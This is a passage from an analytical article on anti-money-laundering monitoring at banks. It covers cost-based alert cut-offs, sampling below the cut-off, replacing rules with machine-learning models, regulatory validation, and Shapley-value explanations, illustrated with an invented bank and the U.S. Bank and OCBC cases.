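Moving from the first row to the second adds 10,000 reviews and finds 150 more cases, at about €3,300 per extra case. Moving to the third adds 60,000 reviews, at about €16,700 per extra case. Finding 95% of all cases would require even more reviews. A board that set that target while pricing a miss at €2,500 would have two contradictory policies.

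The formula also works in reverse, so any cut-off implies a cost for a miss, even if the bank has never estimated that cost. A bank that spends €50 per review and reviews only customers scoring 10% or more is treating a miss as if it cost €500.

### Why the price of a miss is contested

The harm from an undetected crime is the most natural basis for *M*, but it is very hard to estimate. The crime could be anything from a little undeclared income to a terrorist attack. A case worth investigating may not involve a crime, and even if it does, a report might not have led the police to act.

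Penalties are a poor guide to the cost of a missed report, although they are easier to count. In 2018 US authorities penalised U.S. Bank, which had limited its alerts to suit its staffing. Its parent agreed to pay $528 million, and the bank agreed to pay another $70 million to FinCEN, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. When the bank re-examined six months of activity, it filed 2,121 late SARs. Dividing the total penalty by that number gives about $280,000 per report. If a review costs $50, the cut-off would be below 0.02%, which is less than the average chance for a customer the invented model has not flagged. But the penalties covered several years, deliberate concealment from the bank's supervisor and a failure to report one notorious customer, so $280,000 is not a reliable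 estimate of the cost of an ordinary miss.

Penalties also change with policy. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed that once a bank has properly set up its compliance programme, its supervisors could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies (FinCEN, 2026). If the rule takes effect, the expected penalty for an ordinary miss will probably fall, while the harm from the crime stays the same. A bank that based *M* on penalties would then have a reason to raise its cut-off and look at fewer customers. A more defensible approach is to base *M* on harm, then try a range of values to see how far the cut-off moves.

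Putting any price on missed cases also raises a legal objection. A bank's duty to report depends on what it knows, and the legal test of suspicion has no exception for reports that cost more than they seem to be worth. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) shows US regulators applying the same test to structuring, where a bank has to file only if it has grounds to think that a customer is evading the currency reports.

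The formula can therefore guide how hard a bank searches, but not whether it reports what it has found. If the bank's own tests of customers below the cut-off keep leading to SARs on a recognisable group, it can no longer plausibly describe ignoring that group as a choice about how hard to search.

### When there are too few analysts

Nahimana and Gaba treat investigators' time as the binding constraint because a bank cannot operate a system that raises more alerts than its staff can review. Unreviewed alerts do not help the bank catch anyone. When U.S. Bank examined its wire-transfer monitoring in 2013, it found that the system had flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and that staff had reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

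But a bank can hire more analysts. Under the FFIEC's examination procedures, it should not tailor the volume of alerts solely to its existing staffing. The word "solely" allows staffing to be one consideration among several.

Suppose each of the invented bank's 5,000 reviews takes an hour. That is work for about three analysts, but the bank has only two, who can manage 3,200. Dropping the 1,800 lowest-scoring alerts would save €90,000, but if those alerts average a score of 3%, the bank would miss 54 cases, which it prices at €135,000. By its own figures, the bank should hire a third analyst. Until it does, it could raise the cut-off for a fixed period, as long as it records the 54 expected misses as a result of the delay in hiring.

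U.S. Bank, by contrast, capped the number of alerts from the six of its 22 detection queries that generated the most, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). An employee wrote that the number of alerts worked was "based solely on staffing levels". In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators. Staff regularly sampled activity just beyond the caps, and in one year an average of 50% of the transactions they reviewed led to a SAR. Some employees wanted to generate more alerts, but the bank instead stopped the sampling in April 2012.

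If a review costs €50, leaving cases with a 50% yield unreviewed makes sense only if a missed case costs less than €100. No bank would defend that figure in writing, but a bank that sets its cut-off by how many reviewers it has never needs to calculate it.

The Dutch Banking Association suggests that a cut-off could adjust automatically when transaction patterns or resources fluctuate. Adjusting for a seasonal change in payments seems reasonable. But if the cut-off rose whenever analysts left, the system would come close to automating U.S. Bank's caps.

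### Recording and approving the choice

The Dutch Banking Association asks banks to document why they chose a cut-off, along with the supporting analysis. The record should allow someone who was not in the room to repeat the calculation. For the invented bank, it might contain:

- the model version, the 2% cut-off and the date of the next review;
- the values of *R* and *M*, where they came from and the cut-offs that other plausible values would give;
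- the expected 5,000 alerts, 600 cases found and 400 missed, with the uncertainty in the last figure;
- any shortage of analysts and what it costs in missed cases;
- the name of the person who approved the choice, and any objections.

In the US, the FFIEC says that changes to a monitoring system should generally need approval from the bank's anti-money-laundering compliance officer or senior management, and that few people should be able to make them. Approval is a weak check if the approver has not seen the estimate of how much suspicious activity the cut-off misses. At U.S. Bank, staff drafted a presentation for the chief executive that named the alert caps as a weakness, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to them.

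The person who checks the cut-off should also be independent of those who run the system. In 2010 U.S. Bank's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, objected that the employee who had validated the monitoring software was too closely involved in running it. The Wolfsberg Group assigns validation of limits and outputs to the model risk management team, while internal audit examines governance and looks for gaps in coverage.

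### Sampling below the cut-off

The bank's figure for misses has to come from customers whom nobody would normally review. Below-the-line sampling means investigating some of them anyway.

Suppose the invented bank picks 300 of its 995,000 unflagged customers at random and its analysts find none worth investigating. If 1% of unflagged customers were worth investigating, a sample of 300 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence, the sample therefore rules out only rates above about 1%. As a rule of thumb, finding none in *n* cases gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*. One per cent of 995,000 is nearly 10,000 possible misses, compared with the 600 cases the model found, so recall could be anywhere from 6% to 100%.

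The bank in fact has 400 misses, about one per 2,500 unflagged customers, so a random sample of 300 would contain none of them nearly nine times out of ten. To find ten misses, the bank would need about 25,000 random reviews, which would cost €1.25 million, five times what it spends reviewing its alerts. The Dutch Banking Association calls simple random sampling "often impractical" for models that raise their own alerts.

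It is more productive to divide customers into bands by score and sample each band separately. Here the invented bank reviews 1,000 customers from each of three bands:

| Score | Customers | Found in 1,000 reviews | Estimated misses | Range at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 10,000 | 15 | 150 | about 80 to 250 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 60,000 | 3 | 180 | about 40 to 520 |
| Below 0.1% | 925,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 2,800 |

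If the bank had drawn all 3,000 customers at random, it would probably have found only about one case. Sampling by band found 18 and showed which bands they were in. It also tests the cut-off directly. The yield just below the cut-off is 1.5%, less than the 2% at which a review pays for itself, so the cut-off seems about right. If the yield had been 4%, the cut-off would have been too high, or the scores too low. Even with 1,000 reviews, the true yield in that band could be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.5%, so the cut-off could still be too high.

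The main difficulty is estimating the misses in the bottom band. The upper two bands contain about 330 misses. If the bottom band contains none, recall is 65%, but if it contains 2,800, recall is 16%. To get a usable figure, the bank has to assume that the yield keeps falling with the score, as it does from 12% among alerts to 1.5% and then 0.3%. If scores in the bottom band average 0.0076% and are calibrated, the band contains about 70 misses and recall is 60%.

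That estimate depends on the scores being accurate where the bank has almost no evidence. In particular, it would be wrong if the model gave a group of launderers scores close to zero because it had never learned their method. Suppose there were 500 such customers on top of the 1,000 already counted. There would be a 58% chance that the 1,000 reviews in the bottom band found none of them, and true recall would be 40%. A bank also can't assume that yields fall with the score. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), some samples from below Merrill Lynch's cut-off led to SARs more often than samples from above it.

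Extrapolation can also overestimate what a cut-off misses. U.S. Bank's samples from just beyond its caps had an average yield of 50%, but its later look-back produced 24,179 extra alerts and 2,121 SARs, or about one SAR for every eleven alerts. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts transactions and the second counts alerts, but applying the 50% to everything the bank had suppressed would probably have greatly overestimated its misses.

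Cases that the bank learned of by other means offer a partial check on how many the model misses. Suppose that police inquiries or branch staff drew attention to 40 customers and that the bank later reported all of them. If the model had flagged 22 of the 40, this suggests recall of about 55%. The developers must keep these cases out of the training data. The estimate may also be too high, because customers whom police or staff notice may be easier for the model to detect too. Unlike sampling by band, however, this check does not depend on the model's ranking.

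### Lighter reviews and alerts without labels

The estimates above assume that analysts examine sampled cases as carefully as real alerts. The Dutch Banking Association warns that they often do not. A sampled case may get only an initial assessment, with no contact with the customer. If analysts recognise only two-thirds of the cases that they would find in a full review, the estimate of 330 misses in the upper bands should be 495. The estimate can also be too high, because without the customer's explanation an analyst may escalate something innocent. A bank can measure the difference by giving some sampled cases a full review, preferably mixed into the normal queue so that analysts do not know which they are.

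Above-the-line sampling means investigating a sample of the customers who score above the cut-off. It adds little for a model already in use, since analysts review those alerts anyway. It is most useful before launch, particularly for a new type of crime with no past labels. Suppose an anomaly model would flag 4,000 customers, and analysts find six worth pursuing in a sample of 200. The estimated precision is 3%, with a range of about 1% to 6%. This is enough to show that the model finds some customers worth pursuing, but not that its alerts are worth €50 each. To estimate what the model misses, the bank still has to investigate customers below the cut-off.

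### Separate cut-offs for separate crimes

A model can have good overall recall and still almost never detect a particular crime. Suppose 20 of the invented bank's 1,000 customers worth investigating are possible terrorist financiers, and the model flags only two of them. Recall for that crime is 10%, yet flagging all 20 would raise overall recall only from 60% to 61.8%.

The Dutch Banking Association recommends sorting missed cases by type of crime and checking that no type is over-represented. Analysts have to do this by judgement, because a missed case's score is too low for an explanation of the score to be much help. If a crime is so rare that the bank has hardly any missed cases to sort, the bank can still count how many of the model's features relate to that crime. This count indicates whether the model could detect the crime, but not whether it does.

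If the bank has a separate model for each crime, it can also set separate cut-offs. A review for cash structuring might cost €50 and a miss €1,000, which gives a cut-off of 5%. For terrorist financing, a review might cost €100 and a miss €100,000, which gives 0.1%. For tax fraud through chains of trading companies, a review might take a day and cost €400, and a miss might cost €8,000. That also gives 5%, because both costs are eight times those for structuring.

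According to the Dutch Banking Association, such cut-offs can reflect how severe and how frequent each crime is. Severity belongs in the calculation because it changes *M*. Frequency should not matter if the scores are calibrated, because they already include it. But a bank seldom has enough cases of the rarest crimes to calibrate their scores. It can instead review customers from the top of the ranking down and stop when the yield falls below *R*/*M*.

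Separate cut-offs can also miss customers who look slightly suspicious in several ways. Someone who scores 1.5% on each of four models stays below a 2% cut-off on all of them. If the four risks are independent, the chance that at least one is real is nearly 6%, almost three times the cut-off. The Dutch Banking Association suggests training a further model on the outputs of the separate ones to catch such combinations.

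Each cut-off also needs its own below-the-line sample. With six crimes, three score bands per crime and 1,000 reviews per band, the bank would need 18,000 reviews, more than three times its number of alerts. Realistically, it will have to use small samples for some crimes, and it makes sense to keep the larger samples for the crimes where a miss would do the most harm.

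## Deciding whether a model may replace the rules

At a cut-off of 2%, the invented bank's model finds 600 of the 1,000 customers worth investigating. The old rules find 400 and raise four times as many alerts as the model. On these totals alone the bank should switch, but the model misses some of the customers that the rules find.

| | Model flags | Model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
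| Rules flag | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Rules do not flag | 280 | 320 | 600 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The model gains 280 cases and loses 80, and neither system finds the 320 in the bottom row.

A real bank can fill in only part of this table. It knows the top row because analysts have reviewed the rules' alerts. To find the 280, it must review the customers that only the model flags, and it can only estimate the last 320 by sampling below the cut-off.

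The top row is a poor guide by itself. The model catches 320 of the 400 known cases, so testing it on past SARs gives a recall of 80%, but its true recall is 60%. It does better on the known cases because it learned from others like them. Yet a bank that required a model to catch 95% of past SARs would reject this one, even though it finds 50% more cases than the rules do.

### Whether 80 lost cases should block the change

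The Dutch Banking Association's August 2026 white paper calls a "no SAR left behind" standard unrealistic because every detection system misses some cases. It asks instead for a net improvement, such as more SARs in total, fewer false alerts, or fewer missed cases at similar efficiency. The Wolfsberg Group had gone further in August 2025, arguing that the new system should be designed to differ from the old one. In its view, the old rules were a "drag net" that produced many low-quality reports, so some of the cases lost in the switch were never worth reporting, and others may look innocent once the bank considers more than the customer's transactions.

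On these figures, the invented bank would be better off switching to the model. If a missed case costs €2,500 and a review costs €50, catching 200 more cases saves €500,000, and doing 15,000 fewer reviews saves another €750,000. If the bank kept only its rules so that it could still catch the 80 cases that only the rules catch, it would miss the 280 that only the model catches.

Both bodies represent banks, which pay for the reviews and want more freedom to change their systems. The Dutch association also presents its examples of net improvement as alternatives, so a bank would need to meet only one. Taken alone, they would let a bank pass if it cut false alerts but found fewer cases. U.S. Bank's alert caps also cut false alerts. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, the association expects improvement in both effectiveness and efficiency, and across individual crimes.

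A bank must report every suspicion, so it cannot excuse one it failed to report by pointing to 280 others it did. The white paper itself quotes the EU regulation that applies from July 2027, under which "all suspicious transactions, including attempted transactions, should be reported" whatever the amount. But the duty begins with a suspicion, so, as with cases found below the cut-off, it matters whether the 80 have something in common. If many of them deposit cash just under €10,000, the bank would struggle to argue later that it had no reason to suspect the next such customer.

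Supervisors have encouraged new methods without endorsing the net-improvement test. In 2018 the US agencies jointly urged banks to consider innovative approaches and, where appropriate, to "responsibly implement" them, according to the US Treasury. They added that pilot programmes "in and of themselves" should not bring supervisory criticism, according to PYMNTS's *US Regulators Urge Tech Innovation To Combat Financial Crime*. That protects a bank running a trial, but not necessarily one that has switched its rules off. In an example of good practice from the Dutch central bank, AI and models do "another part of the monitoring", which suggests a mixed system more than a complete replacement.

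The 80 cases are therefore a weak reason to reject the model, but they may be a good reason to keep particular rules.

### Replacing some rules and keeping others

Suppose that 2,000 customers trigger both systems. The rules alone then raise 18,000 alerts, which contain the 80 cases. Reviewing them all would cost €900,000, or €11,250 per case, far more than the €2,500 at which the bank prices a miss. But some rules do much better than others:

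| Rule | Alerts the model does not raise | Cases among them | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash above €10,000 | 12,000 | 24 | 0.2% |
| Repeated deposits just under €10,000 | 600 | 36 | 6% |
| Transfers linked to terrorist financing | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| All other rules | 4,900 | 10 | 0.2% |

By the same test as for a cut-off, a rule is worth keeping if the alerts that only it raises have a yield above the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. The structuring rule passes easily. So does the terrorist-financing rule, which needs a yield of only 0.1% even if a review costs €100, because the bank puts the cost of each miss at €100,000. With these two rules alongside the model, the bank reviews 6,100 alerts and finds 646 cases. It misses 34 cases that the full set of rules used to catch, and catching them would cost about €25,000 each.

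In the terrorist-financing row, the model flags only two of the 20 possible terrorist financiers among the bank's customers. If the rules flagged those two and ten others, full replacement would cut the number found from twelve to two, even though the bank's overall recall would rise by half. By the Dutch association's standard of improvement across individual crimes, this model is not ready to replace every rule.

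The Dutch Banking Association would keep rules for simple risks that take only a few forms, such as basic structuring, though it wants banks to test whether the rule is sufficient. Its 2023 guidance adds that replacing a rule may be pointless where the indicator is objective. The Wolfsberg Group recommends combining rules with supervised and unsupervised models.

If a model replaces all the rules, the bank has only one system to maintain, and launderers can no longer stay under a limit they have guessed. The association accepts switching off the rules for one risk at a time or all at once. The gradual route limits the damage from a mistake, but the bank has to redo the table after each step, because when two rules flag the same customer, it can drop either one without losing the case, but not both.

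### Agreeing on the evidence beforehand

A new system will nearly always look better on some measure, so people who choose the measure after seeing the results can justify almost any decision. The association wants everyone involved to agree in advance on the evidence, the criteria and who decides. It also hopes this will prevent trials from running long because nobody has said what would end them.

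The agreement should begin with measures of success. Besides precision and recall, the Wolfsberg Group suggests measuring how well the system covers national crime priorities, how many kinds of risk indicator it uses, and what the authorities and the bank's own reviewers think of the resulting reports. A count of SARs is easier to obtain but also easier to inflate, because a bank can add weaker reports. The invented bank might require at least 100 more cases a year, no more than 7,000 alerts, and no fewer terrorist-financing cases than before. Its model meets the last condition only if the bank keeps the rule.

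The next step is to test both systems on historical data. This data should be more recent than the training data, and each feature should contain only what the bank knew on the date in question. For instance, a count of police inquiries about a customer must leave out the inquiry that led to the SAR.

The bank also has to check how well the model covers each type of crime. It can count how many of the old SARs for each crime the model would have caught. Where there are few SARs, the association suggests dividing each alert's score among the features that contributed to it, then adding up the shares by crime to get a rough number of alerts for each crime. This estimate depends on assigning features to crimes sensibly, but some features, such as total cash deposits, could belong to several crimes.

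A historical test has no outcomes for customers whom the rules never flagged. The hypothetical model raises 3,000 alerts on these customers. If the bank counts them all as false, the model's precision appears to be 6.4% instead of 12%, so experts need to review a sample. If they review 300 and find 28 worth investigating, the full 3,000 probably contain between 200 and 390. Even 200 is well above the 80 cases lost, so the bank can show a net gain by spending about €15,000 on reviews.

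The same experts should grade the lost cases. The Wolfsberg Group considers the quality of SARs that the new system misses relevant, and wants banks that rely on another control to catch them to confirm that it would. Mixing the lost cases with the new ones, and hiding which system raised each, would help the experts resist the temptation to dismiss every lost case as a weak, defensive report.

Finally, the bank should write down when it will return to the rules. At the invented bank, about 417 alerts a month should yield about 50 cases. If the model is working as expected, fewer than one month in a hundred will produce 33 cases or fewer, so a count that low is a reasonable trigger for switching the rules back on while someone investigates. A failure in the data feed should also trigger the switch. The bank can switch back only if it keeps the old rules in working order and has analysts who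 can take on the extra alerts.

### Parallel runs and historical tests

In a parallel run, both systems operate on live payments for a set period. The Wolfsberg Group calls this an "artefact" of less advanced testing environments and prefers tests on historical data. The Dutch association says a parallel run is not required by default, and adds in its 2023 guidance that good performance metrics can make one unnecessary.

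The strongest argument for a historical test is that some crimes are rare. In a six-month parallel run, the invented bank's rules would flag about six possible terrorist financiers, too few to judge the model well. A historical test covering three years would include about 36, and the bank could run it in days. A parallel run is also expensive if analysts review every alert. Over six months, the model's additional alerts would require 1,500 reviews and cost €75,000, while the bank was still paying for the rules.

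But some problems appear only in live use. Historical data may be cleaner than the data that arrive each night. Experts reviewing old alerts will also reach less certain conclusions, because a customer flagged three years ago may have left or may no longer have the papers that would explain the flagged activity. Live use also shows how analysts react to the new alerts. The bank can test the data feeds without taking up analysts' time by having the model score live customers and sending none of them for review, but it then has no review outcomes by which to judge the model.

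A long historical test followed by a few weeks of live running would cover most of this. Any live run in which analysts review alerts is also real monitoring. If the analysts suspect a customer whom only the model flagged, the bank has to report that customer even if it later rejects the model.

### Results at a real bank and on synthetic data

Published comparisons on live customers are rare. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by staff at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, reports one. The bank's model is built to detect money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen funds and pass them on. It uses gradient boosting on 280 features, and its labels come from police seizure orders and analysts' decisions. During one month of live use with three full-time analysts, analysts confirmed over 89% of alerts, up from 61% under the bank's earlier rules.

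| | Earlier rules | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | 211 | 302 |
| Share confirmed as mules | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules (calculated) | about 129 | about 269 |
| False alerts (calculated) | about 82 | about 33 |

This is a strong result because the number of confirmed mules doubled while false alerts fell by more than half. A bank can raise precision by reviewing fewer people, but that alone would not increase the number of mules it confirms. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap of 28 percentage points, which has a 95% range of roughly 20 to 36.

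The design leaves open other explanations for the model's better results. The figures for the rules combine five reports, and nobody randomly assigned customers to the two systems, so a month with unusually many mules would make the model look better than it is. The analysts who confirmed the alerts had also read a computer-written explanation of why each customer looked suspicious, which may have swayed them. One feature counts the police orders a customer has received, and police orders also supply some of the labels. The team split the training and test data by date, but that alone does not prevent the same order from contributing to both the feature and the label.

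These totals also don't show how many of the old rules' cases the model missed. Zhang and colleagues report "60% incremental adverse detection" beyond existing reviews. The phrase is ambiguous, but if it means that 60% of the model's confirmed mules were new to the bank, the other 108 or so were already known, and the rules would have found at least 21 a month that the model missed.

The study's recall of 82% comes from a separate test on reviewed cases only. The model scored between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, and analysts could investigate about 100, so nobody knows how many mules were among the rest. The high precision is a reason to review cases with lower scores too. By the cost formula, the model's cut-off of 0.8 is right only if missing a mule costs at most 1.25 times as much as a review. The team chose 0.8 because it balanced precision and recall, and because a lower cut-off would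 have produced more alerts than the analysts could handle.

Other banks would probably get different numbers. OCBC's rules were right 61% of the time, whereas Nahimana and Gaba cite frequent reports of false-alert rates above 90–95% for rule-based monitoring. Police orders against mules also give a model more reliable labels than most laundering cases do. The study is good evidence that a model can beat rules at one well-defined task in one bank, but weaker evidence that one can replace a whole monitoring system.

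Nahimana and Gaba's model matched OCBC's precision of 89%, but it did so on simulated payments, where every crime is known, and it missed nearly all the laundering. Real money-laundering data are confidential, so simulation is often the only way to compare methods openly. But simulators do not fully reproduce missing records, wrongly filed reports or launderers who adapt. Nahimana and Gaba therefore present their results as evidence for a method of testing, not as a forecast of performance in production.

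Vendors' claims need the most care because a buyer may see neither the data nor the definition of a false alert. Closing 70% of alerts at random would cut false alerts by 70%, but it would also discard 70% of the true cases. A bank should therefore ask a vendor that advertises such a reduction for recall on the same customers, then repeat the test on its own data.

### Independent validation after SR 11-7

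Someone other than the developers should check all this evidence before the bank relies on it. The standard reference used to be SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance on model risk management. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance was still current in early December, according to Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*.

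SR 26-2 keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, independence to be objective and standing to get changes made. They examine the model's design and data, and compare its output with real outcomes. Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or watching it more closely. The same principles apply to a model bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

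At the invented bank, a validator should rebuild the overlap table from the raw records instead of checking the developers' copy. The validator should also draw a separate sample of the model's new alerts and read some of the 80 lost cases in full. Reading the lost cases is the most likely to reveal a pattern the developers missed.

The new guidance also changes what counts as a model. It excludes deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so the €10,000 cash rule would normally not count as a model. The Dutch association took its broader definition, which includes such rules, from SR 11-7. In the US, a bank that replaces a crude rule with a better model now takes on validation work that the rule would not have required, which gives it a small incentive to keep the rule.

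The guidance is not binding. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poorly managed models. The guidance excludes generative AI, so if OCBC were a US bank, it would cover the bank's mule model but not the language model that writes the explanations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for public input on banks' use of AI. In November it issued a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses that term for AI. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework supplements existing practice on model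 risk and sets no new expectations for banks.

### Whether these models need the scrutiny of capital models

The Wolfsberg Group argues that financial-crime models should not sit in the same risk tier as the models banks use to estimate how much capital they need to absorb losses. A serious error in a capital model can threaten the bank itself, but a bank has other ways to notice crime if a financial-crime model fails. Criminals also change their methods quickly, while overlapping reviews by validators, compliance staff and auditors can extend the approval of a new model from weeks to months. An imperfect model that finds additional crime may therefore be better than none. The group partly blames banks themselves, because their policies often treat all models alike and supervisors then hold them to those policies.

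Each month the invented bank waits to replace its rules, it finds about 17 fewer cases than it could. The group also proposes validating a core model fully once, then checking only what differs when another branch of the business adopts it. This seems sensible as long as the customers are similar.

US guidance now gives this position less support. In 2025 the Wolfsberg Group cited a 2021 statement in which US agencies said they "support efforts by banks to innovate and update" their financial-crime systems. But the agencies withdrew that statement together with SR 11-7. Under SR 26-2, models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally count as higher risk than other models, though the bank may still match its scrutiny of a model to how much depends on it.

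A bank may never learn of a launderer its monitoring model missed, whereas errors in a capital model tend to show up eventually as unexpected losses. This weak feedback after launch makes testing before launch more valuable. Once the bank has switched off its rules, it is also much harder to argue that other controls will catch what the model misses. The Wolfsberg Group itself lists sole reliance on one model as a factor that should raise the model's risk rating.

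The scrutiny could therefore depend on how the bank wants to use the model. If the invented bank adds the model and leaves every rule running, it can find the 280 new cases without losing the 80, but it must do 3,000 extra reviews a year. A fairly quick validation would be enough for that. Switching off the rules could lose cases without anyone noticing, and the bank can take longer over that decision because the model is already finding new ones.

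## Explaining a score as rigorously as a rule

An analyst can explain an alert from the €10,000 cash rule by citing the rule. The criterion is exact, rerunning it gives the same result, and a deposit of €10,000 or less would not have raised an alert. But the rule doesn't include a reason why crossing the limit is suspicious. A policy document may include one, but the analyst still has to work out whether it applies to the customer who made the deposit.

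A score of 0.50 comes with none of this. By default a model does not explain its scores, as the Dutch Banking Association notes, so the bank has to add an explanation and then check it. The cash rule's merits, and the one thing it lacks, suggest five tests:

| Test | How to carry it out | Does the cash rule pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Rerun the stored model on the stored inputs and look for the same score and the same reasons | Yes |
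| Faithfulness | Change the features named as reasons and see whether the score moves as the explanation implies | Yes, because the deposit is its only input |
| Stability | Make a trivial change to the inputs and see whether the reasons change more than the score does | Yes |
| Checkable counterfactual | Name a change that would have prevented the alert, then rescore the customer to confirm it | Yes |
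| Link to a named crime risk | Trace each reason to a crime in the bank's risk assessment | Only if someone wrote the link down |

Reproducing an explanation depends mostly on record-keeping. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) defines auditability as the ability to reconstruct which model outputs, evidence and decision rules contributed to a case's outcome. To do this a year later, the bank needs the model version, the cut-off and the customer's features as they stood on the night of the alert, since later corrections to payment records can change those features. Some explanation methods also use random sampling, so the bank has to fix and store the random seed or the reasons will differ slightly on each run.

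The stability test has to allow for sharp changes in the score itself, because even under a rule, a difference of one euro can determine whether a deposit raises an alert. A change in the explanation is worrying when the score stays the same, for example if it is 0.50 on both Monday and Tuesday but the main reason changes from cash deposits to foreign transfers.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the features that would have changed the outcome. The change has to be one that could have happened, so related features should change together. For example, a customer who made fewer deposits would usually also have deposited less in total. The counterfactual helps staff understand the alert, while separate rules govern what the bank may tell the customer.

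### Dividing a score among its features

The most common explanation of a single score is a list of features with a contribution for each. Banks widely use a method called SHAP for this in credit risk and anti-money-laundering work, according to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026). SHAP builds on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among players whose value depends on who else is playing. Here the features are the players and the score is the winnings. The contribution of feature *i* is:

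φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, *n* is the number of features, *S* is any set of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the model has only the features in *S*. The sum runs over every *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The second is the rise in the score when *i* is added to *S*. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average rise in the score from adding that feature when the features are added in random order.

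Take a tiny model, separate from the invented bank's, with two yes-or-no features and a cut-off of 0.12:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 |
| Large cash deposits only | 0.10 |
| High-risk transfers only | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.50 |

For a customer with both features, we can add the features in either order. If cash comes first, it raises the score from 0.02 to 0.10, a rise of 0.08. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.06 to 0.50, a rise of 0.44. Cash's contribution is the average of the two rises, 0.26. For the transfers, the rises are 0.04 and 0.40, which average 0.22. Added to the starting score of 0.02, the two contributions make exactly 0.50.

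The arithmetic is correct, but it could easily mislead an analyst. The score is 0.06 without the cash deposits and 0.10 without the transfers. Both are below the alert threshold of 0.12, so removing either feature closes the alert. Subtracting 0.26 from 0.50, however, leaves 0.24, which suggests that the customer would still have had an alert without the cash deposits.

The contributions are misleading because most of the score comes from the combination of cash and transfers. Cash alone adds 0.08 and transfers alone add 0.04, which leaves 0.36 that appears only when both are present. The formula splits this 0.36 equally between the two features. A different model that scored cash alone at 0.28 and transfers alone at 0.24 would have no interaction, yet it would produce the same contributions of 0.26 and 0.22. In that model, removing either feature would leave the alert open.

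A better display would give the interaction its own line: cash alone +0.08, high-risk transfers alone +0.04, the two together +0.36. This would also prompt the analyst to ask whether the cash funded the transfers. The bank can add the two rescored counterfactuals, 0.06 and 0.10, with almost no extra computation.

Real models have many more features. OCBC's mule model has 280, so the formula would require evaluating more than 10⁸⁴ sets of them. An algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly. According to *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026), it has become close to a default choice for one popular type of boosted-tree fraud model.

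The units can also confuse people. OCBC's contributions are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, so a contribution of +0.34 multiplies the odds by about 1.4. An analyst who reads it as 34 percentage points will greatly overestimate its effect. According to Zhang and colleagues, OCBC also recalibrates the model's raw scores, so the contributions add up to the raw score, not to the probability that the analyst sees.

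### The comparison customer and overlapping features

To calculate a score "without" the cash deposits, the method has to replace them, usually with values from a reference group of customers. The choice of group can determine whether the deposits appear to raise or lower the score.

Suppose the customer in the example owns a restaurant, and the bank compares the customer with other restaurants, all of which make large cash deposits. Replacing the customer's cash feature with a typical restaurant's doesn't change the score, so cash contributes zero. The starting score is now 0.10, and the transfers contribute the remaining 0.40. The model, the customer and the final score are the same as before, but the explanation now shows how the customer differs from other restaurants rather than from people with neither feature. An analyst will probably find this comparison more useful. However, the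 bank has to choose the reference group in advance and show it next to the reasons, or staff could pick whichever comparison suits them.

Overlapping features cause a different problem. Suppose the model measures cash in two ways, by total amount and by number of deposits, and a high value on either has the same effect as high values on both. For a customer who is high on both, the transfers now contribute 0.28 and each cash feature only 0.10. Transfers have moved to the top of the list, although the score is still 0.50. The two cash contributions add up to 0.20, which is less than the original 0.26. To recover 0.26, the bank has to treat the cash features as one group before it calculates any contributions.

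The method can also create impossible customers. If it sets the total amount to zero but keeps the number of deposits, the model has to score someone who made forty deposits worth nothing. The training data contained no such customer, so the result is close to meaningless. The method can instead fill in values that are plausible given the customer's other features, but then a feature the model never uses can get credit for the score because it is correlated with one the model does use.

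*Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* reports an earlier finding by Kumar and colleagues that correlated transaction features can distort Shapley values, and tries to control this by preparing the features consistently. Consistent preparation should make the distortion similar across cases, but would not remove it. OCBC's model is probably affected, because many of its features measure the same behaviour over 7, 30, 90 and 180 days.

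### When methods disagree

A bank can also explain a score with LIME, which makes slightly altered copies of the customer's data, scores them and fits a simple model to the results. The explanation therefore describes how the model behaves near this customer, and it depends on how close the copies are to the original. Even simple methods can give different results. In the two-feature example, removing only cash lowers the score by 0.44 and removing only transfers lowers it by 0.40, while their Shapley values are 0.26 and 0.22. Both sets of figures are correct, but only the removal figures show how much the score would change if one feature were absent.

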